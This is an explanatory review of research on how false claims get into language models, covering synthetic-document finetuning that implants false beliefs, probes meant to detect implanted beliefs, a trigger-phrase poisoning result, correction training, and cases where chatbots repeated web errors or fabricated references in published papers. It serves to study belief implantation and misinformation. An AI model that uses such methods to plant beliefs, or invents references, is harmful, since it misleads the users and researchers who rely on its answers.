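A model that has absorbed the wrong opening date for the Arden bridge might give it only when someone asks for the date. It might also use the date to work out the bridge's age or guess who designed it. In experiments, some implanted errors affect related inferences like these, while others affect little beyond the direct answer. It isn't possible to tell which has happened from the direct answer alone. Later training on the truth usually corrects the direct answer, but it can leave traces of the error or damage other abilities.

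### Three tests of depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply false claims take hold in a finished model. They used synthetic document finetuning, which starts with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model proposes kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises thousands of them. The researchers trained a chatbot on 40,000 such documents, about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the chatbot brought up the claim more often in unrelated conversations.

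Most of the experiments used a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters and implanted one claim at a time. There were 24 claims of varying plausibility.

| Kind of claim | Example | Did it take hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends (5 claims) | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 | Yes, but the original model often found these claims plausible already |
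| Earlier event (5) | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Yes |
| Technical claim (5) | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes, in most tests |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge (9) | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Partly, and it often gave way under scrutiny |

The researchers first tested whether the model used a claim in related reasoning. After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the true or the false version of the claim. The finetuned models generally used the false claims, although less so for the least plausible ones. The false law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers were to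 find planets around other stars. All the documents were in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

A model can pass this test by acting as if the claim were true. Models that saw the claim presented as true in their prompt, without any finetuning, also used it in related reasoning. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether models would maintain the claim when challenged. They told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find mistakes in a text stating the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

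Finetuned models mostly kept their claims, while prompted models often gave theirs up. When told to answer from first principles, the model finetuned on the Kansas claim still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated it. Extra reasoning made little difference. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

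Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The third test was whether the model's internal activity for an implanted claim resembled its activity for real knowledge. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true and the correct versions as false. It did the same for many claims in prompted models, even though those models then abandoned the claims under pressure. The probe's classification is therefore weak evidence of belief.

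In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate the false claims from the true ones. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training text ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model did not necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probes caught, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected those words instead.

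The claims about later events most closely resemble an obscure error on the web, because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted them. Across all 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave the false version predicted success fairly well, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures.

### Consistent documents and credible ones

Slocum and colleagues varied how credible their documents looked by citing well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. The models absorbed the claims about equally well in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the reduction.

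The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story in places, stated it vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Making these documents agree with the story, or state it more directly, increased belief substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less.

Li et al. and Krasheninnikov et al. found that models favour some styles and sources, but the documents in those studies disagreed with one another. In this experiment every document supported the same claim, so the model had no competing version to prefer. Both results could hold if credibility has a small effect when sources conflict and hardly any when they agree, as pages that copy the same mistake do.

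A warning at the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, reduced belief only for the least plausible claims. The original model could recognize the warning when asked about it, but training on the documents still changed its answers. Training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that the claim was true did prevent belief. The model answered truthfully once those instructions were removed.

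Everything after the warning in these documents presented the claim as true. They are therefore more like an article left unchanged under a correction notice than a page debunking a myth, where the whole text is an argument against the myth. The result doesn't mean that a debunking page will teach the myth.

With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, using more kinds of documents greatly increased the model's use of the claim in related reasoning but hardly changed its answers to direct questions.

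### From a wrong answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu used a game called Guess the Capital to test models trained on false capitals. They found that models could give a false answer to nearly every direct question and still rarely act on it.

In each round, a player must pick a country's capital from eight city cards. One card names the true capital, one names the false capital from training, and six name other cities. The player is a fixed rule with no geographic information. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and the player picks the card that best fits the answers. Because the rule is fixed, the player's choice can change only if the model's answers do.

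Researchers trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country and a matching copy of each on true statements. In the direct test, they compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals as endings to a sentence.

| Model | False capital preferred in the direct test | False card picked, after true → false training | True card picked, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0% | 6.9 → 21.3% | 56.5 → 34.4% |
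| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100.0% | 1.6 → 5.6% | 88.7 → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 1.8 → 4.9% | 91.4 → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.4% | 2.4 → 6.8% | 84.7 → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1 → 2.8% | 95.8 → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1 → 13.4% | 88.1 → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3 → 2.7% | 99.4 → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6 → 6.4% | 84.2 → 78.9% |

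The models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time in the direct test, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the game's design, because only four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false card needs at least three of those four answers to win outright. But the gap also appears in single answers. On a question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model leaned towards the false one on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% after true training.

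The direct test also overstates how secure the false capitals were, because it records only which capital scored higher. In separate runs with the same number of false statements, the two smallest models gave the false capital average scores of 0.61 and 0.57 relative to the true one, where 0.5 is a tie. Their training text still contained 465 true statements per country, so a score that matched the frequency of true and false statements would be 0.68.

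The training text probably contributed too. In the runs with the two smallest models, the statements followed only five sentence templates, and models trained on such repetitive text tend to learn to recite statements more than to use them. The study did not test this explanation directly.

A model can also be more likely to carry an error into a related answer if it states the error first. Tian and Rizoiu asked one model which currency people use in the capital of France. It correctly answered the euro when it gave only the currency, but when it had to name the capital first, it answered London and then the pound sterling. Only four prompts, all for this model, met the researchers' strict conditions for a fair comparison. In a broader set of 231 questions, models of this size gave an answer that fitted the false capital 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they didn't.

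### Correct answers and changed decisions

False training can affect a model even when it answers the direct question correctly. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. These cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true card to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 on which the next larger model did. Between two models trained on true statements, such switches occurred on only about three boards at the smallest size and one or two at the next.

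The probabilities show how this can happen. Where the smallest model still ranked the true capital first, its lead had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. A test that records only which answer ranks first would miss almost all of this change.

Training on the false statements also caused mistakes that didn't involve the false capital. Gemma picked the true card 26.4 percentage points less often, but picked the false card only 10.3 points more often. If some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the best match may be a third city. Someone who saw that choice would have no reason to connect it to the false statements.

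General benchmarks are poor at catching such errors. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model that the spleen is on the right side of the body, and the model preferred the false version in all 12 direct checks. In a benchmark of 14,042 questions, only two were directly about the spleen's location, and the model got both right.

### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had reported taking legal action against 183 people, including charging 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson.

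The researchers trained models on 100 passages from the false posts, on corrected versions of the posts, or on neutral text. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters according to the paper's appendix, but Qwen3.5 according to the main text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training text. The researchers then tested the models with twelve prompts for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Ten of the prompts didn't mention arson.

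After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted that police had arrested people for arson, compared with one of 36 after neutral text and three of 36 after corrected posts. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. The number of assertions after training on the false posts varied between runs, from two to eight in 12 answers.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false stories.

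A second experiment, which varied the number and the wording separately, showed that the models had learned the number and the arson story as separate claims. Passages about arson arrests led models to assert such arrests in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when they gave the wrong number, 183. Passages that correctly described criminal charges never led models to assert arson arrests, even when they gave the wrong number.

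After further training, the model gave the wrong number less often, but the story remained. Replies giving 183 as the number of people charged fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but most of the replies that had said 183 now said 133, which was also far too high. Under a rule that applied above 50 or above 100 cases, the replies would have led to wrong decisions in 86 of 96 checks, up from 78 before the further training.

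Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the models lost the exact figure but retained the idea that it was large. This conclusion is only partly convincing, because models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133 and ended with 68 wrong decisions out of 96. The false posts added to the error but can't account for all of it. The evidence that the arrest story persisted is stronger, because the neutral models almost never produced it.

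Models trained on the corrected posts instead of the false ones learned the distinction between charges and other legal action better than they learned the number of people charged. Half of their answers gave a wrong number, often 14. Because these models hadn't been trained on the false posts, this comparison doesn't show whether a correction can undo an error that a model has already learned.

### Correcting a model that has learned the error

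Training a model on true statements repairs its direct answers well. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models that had learned false capitals. They trained the models on true statements about the same countries, because further training on unrelated text leaves such errors in place.

In one study, the false statements had completely replaced the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game they picked the true card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Models that had read true statements from the start scored 88.4% after the same correction.

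The researchers describe this as correction restoring the fact but not the decisions that depend on it. Their detailed results suggest that the models lost the ability to answer yes-or-no questions, rather than that the false belief survived. Before the correction, these models had picked the true card on 81 to 94% of boards, so most of their decisions had not needed repair. Afterwards, they picked the false capital on just 25 of 825 boards, but their yes-or-no answers had become almost random. They answered "true" to about half of the questions, whichever answer was right. The false training had left the models vulnerable to losing this skill during correction, and the study doesn't explain why.

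Correction worked much better in another study, where the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web. The corrected models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons and picked the true card on 82.7% of boards. They sometimes did better and sometimes worse than models that received the correction without earlier false training. But some trace of the error remained. The true capital's lead over the false one was less than half as large as in models that had never learned the error. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the models without false training.

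Both studies used a single small model and three training runs. In similar tests with Llama and Gemma, correction also worsened the decisions of models that had never read false statements, so we can learn little from those results about lasting effects of the errors.

Putting the truth in the prompt can override an absorbed error without further training. When prompts explained the difference between charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on false bushfire posts mentioned arson arrests. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in an implanted claim fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed correct account. But retrieval can also introduce errors. For most kinds of claims, a search that returned the false account swayed the original model about as strongly, even though that model had learned the truth.

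### Is "belief" the right word?

Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a claim when it behaves as if it does. The best-implanted claims meet that standard because models used them in unfamiliar tasks, repeated them in other languages and defended them in arguments.

There is also evidence that these models were not just playing a role. Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It abandoned technical claims and claims about past events much more often than the finetuned models did. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into the words that activity makes more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" became prominent when an original model dealt with a false claim, but not when a model finetuned on that claim did.

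However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model may only be role-playing an implanted belief, or may hold it only in some contexts. Knowing how a claim got into a model doesn't settle whether the model holds it in every context. For example, one of the Llama models that Tian and Rizoiu trained gave the false capital for 1 of 12 countries when asked for the city's name alone, but for 11 when asked for a full sentence.

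A model's answers and decisions can disagree simply because it is bad at the yes-or-no questions. This may be true of the smallest Qwen model, which picked the true card only 56.5% of the time even after true training. It doesn't explain the disagreement in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which played almost perfectly after true training. After false training, that model preferred the false capital in 99.6% of direct comparisons, yet its answers led to the true card on 96.1% of boards. It seems to have been reciting the false capital rather than believing it.

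If a belief is a consistent preference across different questions and wordings, the Kansas claim counts as one and Qwen3.5's false capitals do not. The word "belief" is still useful if researchers test more than one kind of question before applying it. Many claims will fall in between, such as the law of gravity that a model used in calculations but rejected in a critique.

### Differences from pretraining

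These experiments further trained models that had already been pretrained, using a high concentration of false text. Half of the documents Slocum and colleagues used to train each model were synthetic. In Tian and Rizoiu's runs with the two smallest models and 1,000 false statements per country, those statements made up about 35% of the tokens. Even the 1.76% in the bushfire experiment is far more than an obscure error's share of a real corpus.

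Concentrated training has side effects that a few wrong web pages would be unlikely to cause. Sutradhar and Roger found that finetuning a model on a single false claim made it worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Comparing training on a false claim with the same amount of training on a true one helps separate these side effects from the effects of the error itself. In Tian and Rizoiu's runs, one model lost 4.4 percentage points on a general knowledge benchmark after learning a false capital, but an identical model lost 4.1 points after the same amount of training on the true capital.

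Seven of the eight models in the capital game had at most nine billion parameters, and the eighth used only three billion of its 48 billion at a time. Slocum and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes and found that larger models absorbed implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, so size alone seems unlikely to protect a model from a claim that many varied documents support.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on political conversations had less effect on questions further from the original subject, but still affected results on a separate test of gender bias. Ten pages that copy one sentence about the Arden bridge resemble the repetitive capital statements, so their error might not affect much beyond the date.

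## Which web errors have been traced into model answers, and do they return to print?

Researchers have traced at least two errors from the web into chatbots' answers. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" most likely entered models through training, while an invented skin condition called bixonimania most likely reached chatbots through web search. Both errors also appeared in scientific papers. But no published study appears to have followed a single error from a web page into a model, then into a paper, and then into a later model.

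### Vegetative electron microscopy

Laboratories use scanning electron microscopes, but "vegetative electron microscope" is a nonsense phrase. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist noticed it in a paper about breaking down ibuprofen in wastewater. He reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers. He also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, and Magazinov found the phrase in several more papers, most of which had authors from Iran.

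Magazinov suggested that the phrase came from a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to faulty scans of two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*.

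They also describe a second, unrelated mistake. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used "vegetative electron microscopy" in their English captions and abstracts. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a translator or a translation program could easily have confused them. The publisher MDPI later corrected one of the affected papers by changing the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy". This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, since any editor would probably have made the same change.

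The scan and the translation could both have contributed. Magazinov speculated that an AI model had learned the phrase from the scan and that a network of fraudsters had then copied the model's text from paper to paper. This can't explain the papers from 2017 and 2019, because the earliest model known to produce the phrase, OpenAI's GPT-3, came out in 2020. The mistranslation explains those two papers better, but it doesn't explain why a model would add the phrase to text from the 1950s.

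Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers containing the phrase by April 2025. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review and nonstandard phrases among other concerns. Elsevier at first defended the wording in one of its papers. It told Retraction Watch that the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

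### How the tests dated the phrase

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the 1950s articles to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. The researchers also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

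They then compared what was publicly known about the models' training text and concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* explains that they could do this only because OpenAI had listed Common Crawl among GPT-3's sources.

These tests are good evidence that GPT-3's training data included the phrase, since a model would otherwise be unlikely to produce the same odd combination repeatedly. Because the prompts came from the 1950s articles, the result also suggests that the data included a faulty scan, not just the Iranian papers.

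The evidence for Common Crawl is weaker. GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models generally learn more from each pass over a text, so the phrase could have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 learning it. BERT is also a poor comparison, because its developers trained it to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. Anyone can search Common Crawl for the faulty scans, but OpenAI filtered the archive before training GPT-3, so finding them there wouldn't prove they survived the filter.

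The tests also measured only how models continue a passage from a scanned article, which is narrower than belief. Continuing a passage is close to reciting it, and a model can recite a sentence without being able to use it. Snoswell and colleagues don't report whether the models would recommend the technique to someone who asked how to photograph a cell.

The tests also don't show how the phrase got into recent papers. Its use increased in the 2020s, which would fit authors writing with language models, but authors could also have repeated the mistranslation or copied from one another. The wastewater paper matched an advertisement in Farsi that offered authorship for sale, according to the fraud investigator Nicholas Wise, and businesses that sell papers often reuse text. The chemist reported that paper in the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have written it, although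 GPT-3 could have. The tests support Magazinov's account of how models learned the phrase but not his account of how it reached the papers, so Freethink went too far in saying the researchers had "seemingly proven" his theory.

### What an open corpus adds

Researchers can trace an error much further when a model's developers publish its training text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training text of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match parts of a model's answer word for word. If an OLMo model produced "vegetative electron microscopy", a researcher could look up the training documents that contain the phrase, which might be faulty scans, Iranian papers or news stories about the mistake.

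A match establishes that the model had the chance to learn the wording from that document, but not that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same thing from other pages or put together a common phrase by itself. This is a small problem for a rare, meaningless phrase but a large one for a statement such as "irrigation accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals", which thousands of documents may match. Exact matching also misses every page that makes the same claim in different words.

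A causal test would require retraining the model without the suspect documents and checking whether the error disappears. Kandpal and colleagues did something similar for trivia questions, but with a fairly small model, because repeating pretraining takes a lot of compute.

Outsiders can do none of this when the training text is secret. They can compare model generations and probe for memorized wording, as the researchers did with GPT-3, but they can't count the documents or remove them. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Freethink that companies often withhold training details to protect their competitive position. Snoswell and colleagues add that copyright takedowns have made it harder to reconstruct some of these datasets.

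Tracing can also begin only after someone notices an error. The Problematic Paper Screener program now searches new papers for "vegetative electron microscopy", but it can only find phrases that people have already added to its list. Deleting every training document that contains the phrase would be a crude remedy, because it would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

### An invented disease

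Bixonimania is a fake disease that supposedly turns people's eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. Its origin is certain because Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it while teaching students where language models get their information. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it, as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts.

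The team planted warnings that any attentive reader would catch. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), published under the names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, describes a trial of "fifty made-up individuals", which its title calls "an RCT with an r-BS design". The preprint thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery" and reports further funding from the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

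Readers needed some background knowledge to spot other warning signs in the preprint. It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly the range from green to red. It sorts participants into skin types from B to Z, but the real scale it names has only six, numbered I to VI. The condition's name is also wrong for an eye or skin condition, because doctors use "mania" for psychiatric ones.

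The preprint also cites fake research on the disease. Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, including two dated 2023, the year before the team introduced the disease. Someone who looked only at the reference list would have thought that several groups were already studying it.

Chatbots soon repeated the claim. According to Smithsonian magazine's summary of a *Nature* feature, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some questions named the disease, while others asked only about discolored eyelids and blue light.

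Osmanovic Thunström described a typical conversation in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. When she gave only the symptoms, the chatbot suggested common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses, details that closely matched the hoax.

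### Did training or retrieval carry it?

The dates strongly suggest that the earliest answers came from retrieval. The first blog post appeared on 16 March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April. Chatbots were repeating the claim in April, at most about six weeks after the first post and before the second preprint appeared on 6 May. Developers normally need months to collect text, train a model, test it and release it, while a search engine can find a new page within days.

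A chatbot could also have taken the name from the user's question. Asking "Could I have bixonimania?" implies that the disease exists, and a model can answer as if it does without any information about it. Answers that named the disease when the question hadn't are better evidence, because the name must have come from another source.

Later answers could also have come from training. Osmanovic Thunström chose her sources with Common Crawl in mind, and by 2025 a new model could well have been trained on the blog posts or the preprints. But she also mentions that chatbots take in information from the web in real time, and she describes no test that separates training from retrieval, not even a simple one such as asking the same questions with web search turned off. After *Nature* published its feature in April 2026, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. Such a quick change fits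 retrieval best, though the companies may also have intervened directly.

Retrieval would explain why so few documents were enough. No other page on the web mentioned bixonimania, so a search for the word could return only the hoax. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents planted in pretraining data failed to teach models a response to a trigger phrase. Bixonimania is good evidence that chatbots can repeat a claim that only a handful of pages support, but weak evidence of how many pages a model needs in training.

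### The paper that cited the hoax

In November 2024, bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes. In discussing screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They cited the second preprint, and their reference list gives its title almost in full, including "r-BS design".

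The paper states the claim more firmly than the preprint it cites. The preprint's abstract says that the disease "is hypothesized to be linked" to blue light, and the paper drops "hypothesized". This is a small case of transmutation, although the preprint states the link more plainly in its discussion. Where the preprint says that further research is warranted, the paper says that research on the mechanism is under way, which nothing in the preprint supports.

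The journal *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* itself on 10 April, nearly two years after posting it and three days after the *Nature* feature.

No evidence shows that a chatbot gave the authors the reference. They could have found the preprint through an ordinary search for blue light and dark circles. Osmanovic Thunström believes that their paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she didn't report comparing chatbots' answers before and after the paper appeared.

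### Chatbots before and after fact checks

If retrieval can spread a new error within weeks, it should be able to spread a correction just as fast. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested this in August 2026 by asking several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. It asked both before and after publishing its own fact checks.

Several models gave misinformation both times. A new fact check can't change a model's answer unless the model searches the web, and even then the model may find and rely on the false posts instead.

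Another test in the same month was more encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, to write 30 questions about false stories pushed by China, Iran and Russia and put them to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. One story, from Kremlin-aligned outlets, blamed Ukraine for damage that Russian shelling had done to a historic monastery. According to the headline, the chatbots did surprisingly well.

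All 30 stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so a chatbot's answers probably depended mainly on what it found by searching. NewsGuard had already written fact checks of the stories, and reliable news outlets had presumably covered many of the events. The NPR result is therefore reassuring about prominent falsehoods that professionals are refuting, but much less so about obscure errors that have no fact checks or reliable coverage, such as a wrong date on a few little-read pages.

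Full Fact also asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report on the project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as asylum support. For many of the questions, most answers were accurate, and on some of the more sensitive subjects no model repeated the main false claims. More often, the models gave outdated information as if it were current. Old pages are a likely cause, because when a government changes a benefit or a rule, the pages that correctly described the old one stay online, are consistent with one another and may outnumber the new ones for years.

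### Invented references in published papers

Language models also put errors into print that were never on the web, such as fabricated references, which cite publications that don't exist. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models generate 375,440 references on 40 computer science subjects. Depending on the model, 14% to 95% of the references were fabricated.

Authors remove some of these before publishing. Three large audits have tried to measure how many remain.

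CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports on the audit of medicine, which Columbia University researchers published in *The Lancet*. They looked up the identifier attached to each reference in papers from PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles. If the identifier led to a publication with a clearly different title, they searched four databases for the cited title. They counted the reference as fabricated if none of the four had it.

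The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Even so, only about one in 24,000 of the references they checked was fabricated.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues used a statistical method instead in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). They checked references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers and counted those whose titles they couldn't match to any known work. Such references existed long before chatbots, because of typing errors and gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore took the rate before 2023 as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. This method estimates the total number of fake references but doesn't identify which ones are fake.

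Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in papers from conferences on AI and computer security, and 16 people spent about a month checking them.

| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million in biomedicine | 2.5 million in many fields | 56,381 in AI and security |
| References | 97.1 million | 111 million | 2.2 million |
| Years | 2023 to early 2026 | 2020 to 2025 | 2020 to 2025 |
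| What they counted | References whose titles are in none of four databases | Unmatched references above the earlier baseline | Invalid references confirmed by hand |
| Result | 4,046 in 2,810 papers | About 146,932 in 2025 alone | 739 in 604 papers |

The first two results differ greatly, even for the same archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. They estimate that 0.27% of references were invented that month. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025.

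Both methods probably contribute to the gap. The *Lancet* audit could examine only references with an identifier, and an invented paper often has none, so the audit must have missed many. It also counted some real references as invented, since its system was right about 91% of the references it labeled. Zhao and colleagues may have counted too many, because an excess of unmatched references may include real works with garbled titles or kinds of source that authors have recently begun to cite more often. When people checked the references flagged in the audit by Xu and colleagues, only 29% were invalid. Subtracting a baseline removes such false alarms only if their rate stays constant.

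Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative. It is partly a projection, because their data ran only to August 2025 and they assumed the trend would continue through the end of the year. The 4,046 references are best read as a minimum and the 146,932 as a rough estimate.

All three audits found an increase. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 1.61% of papers from 2025, up from an average of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024. The earlier figure is a reminder that people also produce invalid references without AI.

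The evidence that language models caused most of the increase is good but circumstantial. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, and that unmatched references were more common in fields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44 across fields. The *Lancet* researchers note that commercial paper mills and changes in which journals the archive includes may also have contributed.

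### Why editors miss them

Most affected papers contain only one or two invented references among dozens of real ones, as did 2,564 of the 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit. The fakes were on the right subject, had plausible dates and often named real researchers. In one extreme case, 60% of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on a surgical technique were invented.

Journals catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references through to publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, which had 94 usable responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

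That habit could turn one model's invention into a widely cited work, just as physicists once copied a wrong page number from one another's reference lists. Xu and colleagues observed some invalid references spreading from paper to paper. The audit by Zhao and colleagues would tend to miss the most successful examples, because it counts a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it. This rule is sensible for genuine, obscure publications, but it also accepts an invented reference once enough papers have copied it.

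### Changes in what authors cite

Writing with language models may also change how authors use real sources. In the *Citing Less Critically* experiment, models that filled gaps in existing papers often replaced critical citations with approving ones and tended to cite works that already had many citations.

Zhao and colleagues found signs of the second tendency in published work. When an invented reference named authors who could be matched to real people, those people had 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. In papers that contained unmatched references, the valid references also favored prominent authors, compared with the references in similar papers from the same field and month.

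Something other than AI may explain this. Researchers whose papers contained invented references tended to have published much less than their peers, and newcomers to a field may cite its best-known names whatever tools they use. The audit also didn't measure whether the citations were critical or approving, so the evidence that models make citation less critical still comes from an experiment in which they worked without an author's supervision. It isn't known how much the published literature has changed.

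Even a modest shift could matter for claims like the one about beta amyloid, where authors already ignored the critical papers. If models recommend the most cited works, they will direct more authors to the supportive reviews.

### Has anyone shown the full loop?

Proving a full loop would require evidence for three steps: a model learns an error from the web, an author takes the error from the model and publishes it, and a later model learns it from that publication. No known case has evidence for all three.

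There is good evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from faulty scans. It is plausible that some of the 22 papers containing the phrase got it from a model, but no one has shown that any did. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but this isn't evidence that they learned it from those papers, because they could have learned it from the same scans as GPT-3.

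Bixonimania spread from the web to chatbots and to a journal, apparently by separate routes. Its appearance in the journal may have influenced later chatbots, but no one has tested that.

Fabricated references provide the best evidence for the second step, at least in aggregate, because their number rose as language model use grew. On the third step, Xu and colleagues say only that future models trained on these papers may reproduce the invented references. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that he expects such problems to grow as training datasets include more model-written text.

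Invented references would be well suited to a direct test because a fabricated title is usually distinctive and should not appear in any document before a known date. Researchers could train two copies of an open model, one with the papers that cite the invented work and one without them. If only the first copy then recommended the work, that would show that a published invention can pass into a later model.
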